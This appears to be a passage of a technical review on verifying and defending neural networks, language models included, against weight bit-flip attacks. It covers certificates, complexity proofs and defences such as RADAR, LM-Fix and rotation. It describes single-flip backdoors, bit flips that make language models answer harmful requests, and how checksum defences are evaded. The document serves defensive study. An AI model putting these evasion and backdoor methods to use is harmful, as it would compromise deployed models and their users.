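The team proved tolerance in 51 of the 120 tasks and found a counterexample in the other 69. The approximate analysis left 73 tasks unresolved, and 69 of them were real failures, so its bounds were close to exact in this setting.

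Wider networks mostly did better, and the paper concludes that larger networks appear more robust. But the network in the last row, the largest and most accurate of the six, failed on every image, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is a layer with a single unusually large weight. That weight would set a large step size for the whole layer, so flipping the sign bit of any other weight would change it by a large amount relative to its normal value.

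The tasks with fixed images can also be solved without a formal proof, by running every altered network on the single input and comparing the answers. The largest of these six networks has about 420,000 possible single-bit flips, and an ordinary computer can easily run a network this small that many times. A formal proof adds much more when the images may vary, because testing cannot cover every image in a region.

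The team did allow such variation in its tests of wider networks, which had three or five hidden layers of 100 units and about 110,000 to 130,000 parameters. The table combines both designs, both bit widths and all three limits on flips, so each row covers 240 tasks.

| Largest change to a pixel | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 232 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

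In the paper's best results, the team proved for 76 of 80 tasks (95%) that no permitted alteration could change the prediction, with pixel changes of up to 2 and up to four flipped bits in any one parameter. With pixel changes of up to 4, more than a third of the tasks ran out of time. Extending the time limit from one hour to four settled some of these, more often with a proof than a counterexample.

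The team also tested three-layer networks of the same width with sigmoid and tanh activations. The approximate analysis alone proved that the property held in 347 of 360 tasks for sigmoid and 311 of 360 for tanh. It did not establish whether the networks in the remaining tasks were vulnerable.

### What "verified" means in the paper

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that BFAVerifier can verify the absence of bit-flip attacks for most of the networks in their benchmark. This fits their results for the 100-unit networks, since they proved 612 of 720 tasks for those with ReLU. But they proved fewer than half of the tasks for the aircraft networks (14 of 165) and for the small digit classifiers in the reported setting (51 of 120).

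The paper also says that the tool verified the absence of attacks in all 2,160 tasks on the small classifiers. This can only mean that the tool settled every task, either by proving that no attack exists or by finding one, because the 120 tasks reported in detail include 69 successful attacks. The February 2025 preprint lists 360 solved tasks for the three-layer ReLU network with 100 units per layer, but 34 of those timed out, leaving 326 solved.

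The counterexamples are useful because they identify the parameter whose bit flip breaks the property. The owner may also be able to protect only the parameters that the analysis could not prove safe.

### Larger networks, other formats and several flips at once

The largest networks in the study have 512 or 1,024 units per layer and between 1.2 and 6.1 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that BFAVerifier could not verify any of these designs within an hour. One task on a network with three layers of 512 units took about 14 hours, even though it allowed only one flip and pixel changes of up to 2. ResNet-18, which progressive bit search ruined with 13 flips, has roughly ten times as many parameters as that network. Language models have thousands of times as many.

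BFAVerifier can in principle handle convolutional networks by treating each shared weight as one parameter that appears in several places. The team expects looser bounds for these networks, because the analysis would have to approximate the altered weight's effect several times. It did not test any convolutional networks.

The method could in principle extend to floating-point networks, since it needs only an interval that contains the flipped values. But a flip in the leading exponent bit makes that interval so wide that it will rarely lead to a proof. Zhang and colleagues leave this extension open and argue that demonstrating attacks is more practical for these networks, because an attacker can almost always compromise them. Even in a quantized network, the proofs cover only the integer weights and biases, not the floating-point step sizes.

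A proof also covers only the inputs in its region. A trigger patch changes some pixels far more than the 2 or 4 levels in these experiments, so a proof for that region would not rule out a single-flip backdoor such as SoleFlip. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports that SoleFlip succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with no measurable loss of accuracy on normal images. BFAVerifier does accept a separate range for each pixel, so an owner could let the pixels in one corner take any value and try to prove that no single flip makes a patch there effective. The bounds would be much looser, and the team did not try this.

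The most serious limitation is that the analysis covers only one altered parameter, while real Rowhammer attacks have altered several. SymPoly can let several weights vary at once, so the main obstacle is the number of combinations. The approximate analysis took about 30 seconds to check the 8,280 parameters of the smallest digit classifier for one image. At the same speed per case, checking that network's 34 million pairs of parameters would take about 35 hours. A network with 110,000 parameters has 6 billion pairs, which would take more than a year to check. The team plans to explore grouping pairs and using newer techniques to tighten the bounds in future work. No successor seems to have solved the problem by October 2026.

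## Certificates for small changes to every weight, and why exact answers are hard

BFAVerifier allows a large change to one parameter, while a weight-perturbation certificate allows every weight to change at once by up to a small amount δ. One calculation covers all combinations of these changes. But the largest provably safe δ is usually far smaller than the change caused by a bit flip.

### How far the weights of the small network can move

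At the input (1, 1), the small network's first hidden sum is −1. If all eight weights may move by up to δ, this sum can rise to at most −1 + 2δ, so the unit stays off as long as δ is below 0.5. The second hidden unit then has some value h between 1 − 2δ and 1 + 2δ, and each score is h times one output weight. The weight for class 1 is at least −δ and the weight for class 2 is at most −1/7 + δ, so the lead of class 1 is at least

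(1/7 − 2δ) × h

This is positive for every δ below 1/14, or about 0.071. At 1/14 the two scores can tie, and beyond it class 2 can win. The same limit holds for every input between 0.9 and 1.1, because h stays positive and the first unit stays off there too.

The smallest change a single bit flip makes in this network is 0.1, from the lowest bit of a hidden weight, which exceeds the certificate's limit of 1/14. Flipping the sign bit of an output weight changes that weight by 8/7, sixteen times the limit. The certificate therefore covers none of the 32 single flips, although 30 of them are harmless.

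Setting a separate limit for each layer covers more flips. If only the hidden weights change, class 1 keeps its lead for every δ below 0.5. That covers 12 of the 32 flips and every combination of flips that changes each hidden weight by less than 0.5. It doesn't cover flipping the sign bit of any of the four hidden weights, which changes the weight by 0.8 but is harmless on its own.

### Passing intervals through a layer

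In a larger network, a program has to find such limits by passing bounds from layer to layer. Ordinary interval arithmetic multiplies an uncertain input by a known weight. Here both are uncertain. If an input lies within r of c, and its weight lies within δ of w, their product is at most

wc + |w|r + δ|c| + δr

and at least wc minus the other three terms. The program adds these bounds over all the inputs to a unit, applies ReLU to both ends and moves on to the next layer. The term |w|r carries forward the errors of earlier layers, δ|c| is the error from this layer's own weights, and δr is the product of the two errors.

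In the first layer at a fixed input, r is 0 and the bound on each sum is exact. From the second layer on, the bounds can be too loose for two reasons. The first is that the formula gives every term its worst sign, even when those signs can't occur together. In the small network, pushing class 2's score up requires raising its weight from −1/7 while h falls. The product of these two changes lowers the score slightly, but the formula treats it as an increase. Multiplying the weight by h at all four combinations of their end points and taking the smallest and largest results avoids this.

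The other reason is that interval arithmetic treats related values as independent. Both scores in the small network are multiples of h, yet the method pairs the largest h with class 1's negative weight and the smallest h with class 2's. With δ = 1/15, it calculates that class 1's score could be as low as −0.076 and class 2's as high as −0.066, so the proof fails. But no single h gives both values, and class 1 actually leads by at least 0.008.

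Two published formulas for these bounds, described below, lose more. The table applies them to the small network at (1, 1).

| Method | Proves class 1 safe for every δ below |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.071 (1/14) |
| Interval arithmetic with exact products | 0.0625 (1/16) |
| Formula above, from Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* | 0.057 |
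| Closed formula from Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* | 0.023 |

The gaps are modest here because the network has only two layers. In a deep network, each layer can multiply the error it receives by the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights. For a unit with 100 inputs and weights of typical size 0.1, that sum is 10, so the bounds could widen tenfold per layer even if the real errors mostly cancelled.

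### The first certificates, layer by layer

Weng and colleagues sought the smallest lead that the correct class can have over any other class when every weight stays within δ of its original value. If that lead is positive, the prediction at that input is safe from such changes. Finding it exactly is too slow for large networks, so they compute a lower bound instead. The bound shrinks as δ grows, so they use binary search to approximate the largest δ they can prove safe.

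When only one layer's weights change, the values entering that layer are known exactly. The method then encloses each later ReLU between two parallel lines, with the upper line taken from DeepPoly and the lower one passing through the origin. This bounds the final scores by linear functions of the altered weights, whose extremes have a simple formula. When several layers change, the method uses these linear bounds up to the second altered layer and intervals from there on.

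The published sizes are for one layer at a time. The team tested ten-layer fully connected networks on four image collections and compared the certified sizes with an existing attack that makes small changes to the weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images. The ranges in the table cover the four collections.

| Altered layer | Certified δ | Largest change to a weight in the attack |
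|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 to 0.000004 | 0.023 to 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000024 to 0.000056 | 0.027 to 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 to 0.0008 | 0.035 to 0.056 |
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 to 0.035 | 0.073 to 0.15 |

In the output layer, the attack's changes are 3 to 9 times the certified size, so the certificate gives useful information about the real limit. In layer 7, they are thousands of times the certified size. The paper attributes the decline in certified size partly to looser bounds, but it also takes the fact that both sizes fall in earlier layers as a sign that those layers are more vulnerable. Looser bounds probably explain most of the decline, because from layer 10 to layer 7 the certified size falls by a factor of 4,000 to 9,000, while the attack's changes shrink by a factor of only about 2 to 4.5. A smaller attack may exist, so the true limits could lie anywhere between the two columns.

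Certificates for single layers don't combine into one for the whole network. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two weights of 1 in succession and the result must stay above 0.5. Either weight can fall to 0.51 if the other stays at 1, but if both fall to 0.6, the result is 0.36, which is below the threshold.

### A closed formula for all layers

Tsai and colleagues derived a formula that covers changes in every layer without tracking an interval for each unit. It adds up one error term per layer. For a layer before the output, the term is

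δ × (sum of the layer's inputs) × (growth through later layers) × (difference between the two classes' output weights)

Here the formula uses the absolute values of the inputs and differences, and it calculates the growth by multiplying together the largest row sum of each later weight matrix. To allow for errors in earlier layers, the formula uses the largest total input that those errors could produce. The output layer adds 2δ times its own largest total input. The prediction is safe if these terms add up to less than the original lead.

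In the small network, the formula loses precision at the first hidden unit. That unit is off and stays off, so the large weights leaving it do not affect the output. The formula still includes them in the difference between the classes, which is why its limit is about a third of the true one. But the formula is simple and takes little enough compute to add to the training loss, which steers training toward networks with a small worst-case error.

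The team did this for a four-layer digit classifier and tested the result with a gradient attack that could change every weight by up to δ. The paper reports accuracy under this attack, but no certified perturbation sizes.

| Change allowed in every weight | Standard training | Training with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.008 | 9.7% | 39.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% |

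Loose bounds only partly explain why these certificates are hard to obtain. In a layer whose largest weight is 1, one 8-bit step is about 0.008. Coordinated changes of that size to every weight reduced the standard network to guessing, so even an exact method could not certify that network's predictions on most images against a one-step change to every weight.

Training for robustness to weight changes helped a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but it lowered the network's accuracy without an attack. With standard training, accuracy was 58.7% and fell to 13.1% when every weight could move by 0.001. The version most robust against changes of that size kept 38.7% accuracy under attack, but had only 42.7% without one.

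### Rounding, drift and analogue noise

These certificates suit small errors spread over many weights, most clearly those from rounding. Before quantization, the small network's scores at (1, 1) were 0 and −0.2, and the same calculation as above gives a limit of 0.1 instead of 1/14. Rounding to the nearest step moves a hidden weight by at most 0.05 and an output weight by at most 1/14. Both are below 0.1, so the certificate proves, before the network is quantized, that rounding can't change its prediction at this input.

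Published certificates are often too small to cover even the rounding from converting weights to 16-bit floating point, which moves a weight below 1 in magnitude by at most 0.00024. In the ten-layer networks, the certificates for layers 9 and 10 cover that change, but those for layers 7 and 8 do not.

Weng and colleagues also used their certificates to guide quantization. They required each rounded weight to stay within a distance taken from the certified sizes for 100 training images. In experiments on photographs of house numbers, this raised the accuracy of a quantized eight-layer network by around 10%. The certificates don't guarantee this improvement, because the team usually set the distance at the median certified size, which is too large for half of those images. Each certificate also assumed that only one layer changes, whereas quantization changes them all.

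These certificates suit analogue accelerators, such as those built on memristive hardware, because every stored value is slightly wrong and can drift with time. A certificate holds as long as no weight has drifted by more than δ, whatever the pattern of the errors. Someone still has to measure the drift, and the guarantee no longer applies if a single faulty cell moves one weight by more than δ, as a bit flip nearly always does.

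### Guarantees for random bit errors

Worst-case bounds assume that all the errors shift a unit's sum in the same direction, but random errors partly cancel. Suppose a unit has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit image, all equal to 1. If each weight may move by up to δ, the worst case shifts the sum by 784δ. If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation δ, the typical shift is √784 × δ, or 28δ.

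This difference matters for chips that run at reduced voltage, which saves energy but makes some bits wrong. According to Tsai and colleagues, a 2021 study by Stutz and colleagues showed that networks trained to withstand random bit flips are well suited to such chips. Sampling can estimate, with a stated confidence, how often the network will be wrong at a given bit error rate, which is the useful thing to know for these chips.

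The tester draws an image and a random pattern of flipped bits, runs the altered network, records whether it is wrong and repeats this n times with independent draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

with probability at most α. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, and the margin is about 4.8 percentage points after 1,000 draws and 1.5 points after 10,000. The margin doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the method works for networks far too large for any verifier.

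A result for random bit flips gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. If every bit in the small network flips independently with probability 0.001, the prediction at (1, 1) is right at least 99.75% of the time, but an attacker who can flip either of the two harmful sign bits can make it wrong every time.

The guarantee also depends on the error pattern used in the test. If a chip's errors recur in the same places, an average over random patterns describes the average performance of many such chips, and an individual chip can perform much worse than that average.

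### When the weights themselves are unknown

The certificates above are sound but incomplete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives strong evidence that no complete method could be nearly as fast, at least when weights can take any value in an interval and some are shared between connections.

In ordinary verification, the weights are constants. Once a solver has guessed which ReLUs are on, the remaining constraints are linear in the unknown inputs, and linear programming can solve them quickly. If the weights are unknown too, each connection multiplies two unknowns, so ten layers can produce a polynomial of degree ten or more.

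Wurm proves that deciding whether some permitted setting of the weights leads to a forbidden output is complete for the class ∃ℝ (the "existential theory of the reals"), meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces efficiently to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For ReLU networks, the safety question of whether every permitted setting is acceptable is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ. ∃ℝ is at least as hard as NP and probably harder. A solution to an NP problem is always short enough to write down and check, but the solution of a polynomial system may consist of irrational numbers, so there may be no short solution to check.

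The proof builds polynomial equations out of network parts:

1. Fix the input at 1. A unit whose only incoming weight is a then has the value a, and another can have the value b in the same way.
2. Use a third weight q on two connections. One runs from the input and produces q, and the other multiplies a by q.
3. Ask whether the outputs can satisfy q = b and qa = 1. They can only do so if a × b = 1.
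4. Express sums such as a + b = c as direct conditions on the outputs.

Earlier work had shown that deciding whether such sum and reciprocal equations have a common solution is ∃ℝ-complete, even when each variable is restricted to a very narrow range.

The construction uses no ReLU and a single fixed input. If the weights were known, running the network once would answer the question. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the width of the intervals shrinks in inverse proportion to any fixed power of the number of parameters. Better analogue components would therefore make the network safer, but exact verification would not move to an easier complexity class.

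Wurm concludes that no mixed-integer linear program of reasonable size can express the problem in general, unless ∃ℝ equals NP. This rules out extending current complete verifiers by simply treating the uncertain weights as additional variables. Complete methods for polynomial systems are practical only for small numbers of unknowns. That leaves bounds like those above for realistic networks, perhaps tightened by splitting the intervals.

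Wurm's abstract describes uncertain parameters as the fault model of bit-flip attacks, among others, but the theorem doesn't apply to flips in a quantized network. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so BFAVerifier can encode them with binary variables, which keeps the constraints linear and the problem NP-complete. Wurm similarly shows that repairing a network is in a lower complexity class when the new weights are restricted to a finite grid than when they are continuous.

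The proof also needs the weight q to appear on two connections, as in convolutional layers. It is an open question whether the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete without shared weights, and how hard it is when only one weight is uncertain. The fully connected networks that Weng, Tsai and their colleagues certified have no shared weights, so the theorem doesn't show how hard an exact answer is for them. If some weights can be uncertain while others stay fixed, the problem is still at least as hard as ordinary verification, because an uncertain weight multiplying a fixed input of 1 acts like an uncertain input.

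### When the weights are noisy but known

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether hard verification problems depend on finely tuned weights, in which case a little random noise would make them easy. The noise changes the weights once, before verification starts, and the verifier can read the changed weights, so only the inputs are unknown.

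| | Wurm's question | Soltanalian's question |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | any values in given intervals | fixed and known after one random change |
| What the verifier must cover | all permitted weights and inputs | all permitted inputs |
| Result | ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU, with shared weights | no exact method is fast on average for every starting network, under a standard assumption |

In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst network they can, random noise disturbs every weight and bias, and the running time is averaged over the noise. This approach explains why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice despite slow worst cases. For exact ReLU verification, however, Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly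 with a small chance of error, which most researchers think is unlikely.

The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest possible output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It is already NP-hard to tell formulas with u = 0 from those with u at least m/10. A threshold halfway between the two cases leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

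The proof must show that the noise is unlikely to push the output across that threshold. It uses its own weight-perturbation certificate, which bounds the change in output by multiplying the size of each parameter's change by a fixed factor and adding the results. The factor is 2 for a hidden weight and less than 1 for an output weight. When the parameters lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005), this sum stays below the margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The noisy network therefore almost always gives the same answer as the original, so a fast verifier for noisy networks would solve the hard formulas.

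This works only if the margin grows with the network. In a numerical check, the noise level at which the certificate held half the time stayed near 0.0011 as the network grew from 1 block to 128, because the margin grew too. When the margin stayed fixed, that level fell to 0.0000085.

In this theorem, the starting network is a worst case and only the noise is random. Soltanalian states that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, with or without noise. Both complexity papers are recent (Wurm's is dated 25 September 2026), so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs. Both authors say what remains unproved and disclose that language models helped develop the arguments and the text.

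## Detecting altered weights and building networks that tolerate them

The proofs in the last two sections cover small networks or small changes, so the owner of a large model has to rely on other defences. These can detect that a weight has changed, restore its correct value, or tolerate the change, which means reducing the harm it does whether or not anyone notices it. A defence can do one of these well and another badly, and many look much weaker against an attacker who knows how they work.

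### How two flips can cancel in a checksum

A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data, in the simplest case by adding up the values in it. The owner computes it from the intact weights, stores it somewhere safe and recomputes it later. If the two numbers differ, the weights have changed.

The output layer of the small network stores the integers −7, 0, 6 and −1, which add up to −2. Flipping the sign bit of the 0 turns it into −8 and the sum into −10, which reveals the change. But suppose an attacker also flips the sign bit of the −1, turning it into 7. The sum is then

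−7 − 8 + 6 + 7 = −2

One flip subtracts 8 and the other adds 8, so the checksum is correct again. Each flip alone changes the network's prediction, and together they give class 2 an even larger lead.

The owner can make such a pair hard to plan by reversing the signs of some weights before adding, with a secret key determining which ones. If the key reverses only the last weight's sign, the intact layer gives −7 + 0 + 6 + 1 = 0, and the altered one gives −7 − 8 + 6 − 7 = −16. An attacker without the key can't tell which flips will cancel. But if the signs are random, any given pair of sign-bit flips still cancels half the time.

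A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 practically eliminates this risk. It mixes the bits so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find a second set of weights with the same 256-bit result, even though the method is public. The owner still has to keep the reference hash where the attacker can't replace it. A single hash also doesn't show where the change is, so locating it requires a separate hash for each block of weights.

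### RADAR: a two-bit checksum for each group of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, built a keyed sum into the inference of 8-bit image classifiers. They first ran progressive bit search 100 times on each of two networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 hit sign bits, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Most of them turned a small weight into a large one. The checksum therefore concentrates on sign bits:

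1. Divide each layer's weights into groups, taking the members of each group from places far apart in the layer.
2. Reverse the signs of some weights according to a 16-bit secret key, and add up each group to get a sum M.
3. Keep two bits: whether M/128, rounded down, is odd, and whether M/256, rounded down, is odd.
4. Recompute these bits whenever weights move from DRAM to the processor chip, and compare them with reference bits stored on the chip.
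5. If they differ, set every weight in the group to zero.

A single sign-bit flip changes M by 128, which always changes the first bit. Two flips that don't cancel change M by 256, which changes the second bit. Four flips that all shift M in the same direction change it by 512, which leaves both bits unchanged.

RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips in ResNet-18. With 512 weights per group, the reference bits took up 5.6 KB, and the scheme added 1.8% to inference time on a simulated processor. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard code for catching accidental errors, added nearly 10% and needed 36.4 KB. The paper rejects general-purpose hashes such as MD5 as having too much overhead but gives no measurements for them.

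Setting a group to zero loses its original weights, but most of them were close to zero anyway. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and zeroing raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The abstract's figure of over 69% is higher than any recovery result in the paper's table.

This repair fails when faults are widespread. *Rotated Robustness* reports tests of RADAR on four language models with 3 in every 10,000 bits flipped at random. At that rate, about one in seven groups of 512 weights contains a flipped sign bit, so the repair erased a large part of the model. All 1,000 trials on each model ended in failure, compared with at most 3.4% without any defence.

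Li and colleagues tested RADAR against an attacker who knew about the checksum but not the key or the grouping. The attacker added ten flips in opposite directions to cancel the first ten flips' effect on the checksum. Detection fell sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed near its usual level when each group's weights came from different places. An attacker who avoided the sign bits needed about 30 flips instead of 10 on ResNet-20, and a third checksum bit can detect those flips.

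An attacker who also knows the key and the grouping can get past RADAR easily. *Rotated Robustness* took one known fatal flip in each of three language models and added a second flip in the same group, which cancelled the first flip's effect on the checksum. All three models failed. RADAR's protection against a deliberate attack therefore depends on keeping the key and the grouping secret.

### Using the model's output as a checksum

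The output on a fixed test input can also reveal a change. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the same test text at every check and compares the numbers from its last layer with a stored copy. This can expose errors in the processor's cache or arithmetic as well as in the weights.

The check detects more flips with longer texts. In a version of Llama 3.2 3B with 8-bit floating-point weights, it detected 8% of random single flips with a text of one token, 68% with ten tokens, 97% with 200 and 99% with 1,000. Across ten models, it detected between 91% and almost 100% of single flips with 200 tokens. Running the check after every prompt added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and barely affected how well the models predicted text.

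A flip that doesn't change the network's output on the test input can still change it on other inputs. In the small network, the flip that implants the backdoor described earlier leaves the output at (1, 1) unchanged, so testing only that input would miss it.

The team also tried two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a language model answer harmful requests, and the check detected all of them. These attacks were not designed to evade the check. An attacker who knew the test text could look for flips that leave its output unchanged, so the owner should at least keep the text secret. The comparison also needs hardware that repeats a calculation exactly, because any difference in rounding would cause a false alarm.

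### The gap between check and use

A check shows only what the weights were when the program read them. If a program hashes the weights, finds them correct and starts an inference a millisecond later, a flip during that millisecond can still make the inference wrong. This risk depends on when the checks happen.

| Time of check | Faults that can escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| once, at loading | every later fault | one pass over the weights |
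| at intervals | flips that do their harm before the next check, and brief faults | one pass or test per interval |
| after each answer, before releasing it | brief faults that have ended by then | one pass or test per answer |
| at every read from memory | faults on the chip after the check | extra work whenever the processor uses a weight |

When weights are checked at intervals, a flip at a random moment goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. Long intervals may be unsafe, because an attacker can map the weak memory cells beforehand. With such a map, DeepHammer needed only minutes. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that long intervals are safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing about 30 hours of hammering per memory bank to obtain one useful flip on a GPU, but an attacker can spend those hours on the mapping.

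Their better suggestion is to run the test after the program generates an answer but before it releases that answer. The test can then reveal a weight that changed during generation and stayed changed, which a test run before generation would miss.

RADAR checks the weights as they arrive on the chip and then computes with that same copy, so a flip in DRAM after the check doesn't affect the computation. It assumes that nobody can alter memory on the chip, so it doesn't protect against a laser or electromagnetic pulse that does.

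Checking the weights at every read slows language models on GPUs considerably. *Rotated Robustness* implemented RADAR's checksum on an Nvidia H200. The checksum slowed prompt processing by 2% to 5% and the generation of each new token by up to 131%. Generating a token takes little arithmetic per weight, so most of the time is spent reading memory, and the checksum adds a second read. If the GPU does fetch the weights twice, there is again a short gap between check and use in which they could be altered.

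Computing a cryptographic hash at every read would be even harder. The protected weights of Qwen2.5-7B take up 6.1 GiB, and the undefended model needed 36 milliseconds per token in these tests, so the hash would have to process about 170 GiB per second. It is more practical to hash the weights at loading and at intervals, and to use sums that take less computation at every read.

### Putting the right values back

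Reloading the stored model restores every weight exactly, but it can be slow for a large model, especially on a device that has to download it. A program can instead use a little extra stored data to work out the original values.

The small network's output weights form a grid with one row per output. The first row contains −7 and 0, and the second contains 6 and −1. The rows add up to −7 and 5, and both columns add up to −1. If the last weight flips from −1 to 7, the sums of the second row and the second column both rise by 8. The wrong weight is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 8 restores it.

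LM-Fix extends this principle by storing several weighted sums per layer, which give it enough equations to solve for up to 50 wrong parameters. It treats the stored bits as integers, so rounding can't affect the result. The extra data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and Tahmasivand and colleagues report that a repair was more than 100 times faster than a full reload.

A repaired weight is still in the same weak memory cell, so an attacker can flip it again. To prevent this, the owner also has to move the data or remove the attacker's program. LM-Fix alerts an administrator if faults keep returning.

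### Clipping, binary weights and training with errors

Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range. In a floating-point network, a program can clip weights while the network is running by replacing any weight outside the range with the nearest allowed value. A weight that a bit flip has raised to 10^37 is then reduced to no more than the layer's usual maximum.

In a quantized network, clipping weights helps more during training, because it keeps a single large weight from raising the step size of its layer. If training lowers a layer's largest weight from 1 to 0.1, flipping the sign bit of a weight in that layer changes it by a tenth as much.

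Clipping doesn't stop flips that keep a weight within the allowed range. In the small network's output layer, clipping to 7 steps would turn −8 into −7 and leave 7 unchanged, so both harmful flips would still change the prediction. Clipping to a layer's range also wouldn't stop Guo and colleagues' single-flip attack on language models, because its flips keep weights within that range.

Binary weights further limit the effect of a bit flip. Each weight is a single bit that stands for +a or −a, where a is usually shared by many weights. A flip reverses the weight's sign, which changes its value by 2a but can't make it larger in magnitude than the others.

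*RA-BNN* (2021) proposes a binary network as a complete defence, provided it withstands 5,000 flips. The 8-bit networks in its comparison failed after 17 to 34 flips. The paper bases its limit on an earlier experiment that took 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take about seven months. That rate may no longer be a safe assumption, because GPUThor produced over 14,000 flips per memory bank on an unprotected GPU in 2026, although it didn't choose which bits to flip.

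Targeted attacks also weaken the case for binary weights. Rakin and colleagues searched for bit flips that make a network misclassify one class as another, and tested this attack on networks trained with an earlier binarization defence. It needed about five times as many flips as it did without the defence, but still tens at most, and succeeded more than 97% of the time. Against piece-wise clustering, a looser form of binarization, it needed about twice as many flips as without a defence.

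Training a network with simulated bit errors tends to produce weights that still work when some bits are wrong. At each step, the program flips random bits in a copy of the quantized weights, measures the loss with that copy and adjusts the original weights to reduce that loss.

Good results under random errors, like the statistical guarantees in the previous section, don't apply to an attacker who searches the finished network for weak bits. Training can instead simulate flips chosen by such a search, but the network then resists only attacks similar to that search. Running the search at every training step also takes a lot of computation, and for a large language model even ordinary retraining can take too much.

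### Several exits instead of one

Many targeted attacks change only the last layer. One defence attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers and lets inputs exit at different points, so that flips in the last layer affect only inputs that reach it.

*Aegis* (2023) reports tests against attackers who know about these exits and flip bits in each exit's final layer. SDN, an earlier design with several exits, failed against a backdoor attack adapted in this way and was more vulnerable than an undefended network to an adapted version of Bai and colleagues' attack on single images. Aegis distributes inputs evenly over the exits, which forces the attacker to flip more bits, and it still reduced the success of the adapted single-image attack.

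### Rotated Robustness: spreading out exceptional values

*Rotated Robustness* begins by testing how random faults affect OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, which produced about 200,000 flips per trial. The model kept working in 474 of 500 trials, but in the other 26 its perplexity rose from about 25 to over 100, the paper's threshold for failure. In the worst trial, perplexity reached 6,442.

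The researchers traced some of these failures and could reproduce them with a single flip. The harmful flips hit weights that multiply the same internal value, which reached about 6 while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A given change in one of these weights therefore had about 30 times its usual effect.

The defence mixes such exceptional values with ordinary ones. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. If Q is a matrix whose inverse is its transpose Qᵀ, then

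XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The program can therefore store QᵀW instead of W and multiply the inputs by Q first, which gives the same result apart from rounding. The simplest such matrix turns two values (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so (6, 0) becomes about (4.2, 4.2). Repeating this with more pairs can spread the 6 over 512 values of about 0.27 each. The method doesn't require retraining. It ranks a layer's inputs by their largest size on sample text and mixes the largest ones most widely.

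The small network has too few values to benefit much. At (1, 1), its hidden values (0, 1) become (0.71, −0.71), and the stored output weights −7, 0, 6 and −1 become −7, −7, 5 and 7. The outputs are still 0 and −1/7. The worst flip in this layer now gives class 2 a lead of 3/7 instead of 1, but any one of four flips changes the prediction, up from two. Spreading the sensitivity over two values leaves both sensitive, while a layer with thousands of values can dilute it far more.

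The team then tested larger models with the same rate of random flips, 1,000 trials each.

| Model | Failures without defence | Worst perplexity without defence | Failures with rotation | Worst perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | about 32,500 | 0 | 8.4 |

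The failure counts are convincing only for Qwen2.5-7B, since a model that fails once or twice in 1,000 trials could easily have no failures in the next 1,000. The worst perplexity clearly fell for all four models. QuaRot, an existing rotation method for making quantization more accurate, did equally well here.

To test the defense against flips chosen by an attacker, the team ran a new progressive bit search on each defended model. Without a defense, the eight models failed after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M failed after 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99, while the other six were still working when the tests stopped at 100. QuaRot did as well as rotation on the five largest models but worse on the three smallest. After 100 flips, the rotated Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on a selection of MMLU questions, close to its normal score.

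In that test, the attacker could read the rotated weights but didn't know the defence's settings. A narrower test assumed an attacker with full knowledge. The researchers took one known fatal flip in each of three undefended models and counted how many stored bits an attacker would have to change to cause the same error after rotation. The counts were 1,906 for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. With FaR, an earlier defence that rewires vulnerable connections, changing between one and six bits was enough.

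According to the paper, these counts are not minimums for every possible attack. In its own search, 79 flips were enough to break the rotated OPT-125M, which confirms this. Nobody has yet shown how few flips an attacker would need with a search designed around the rotation.

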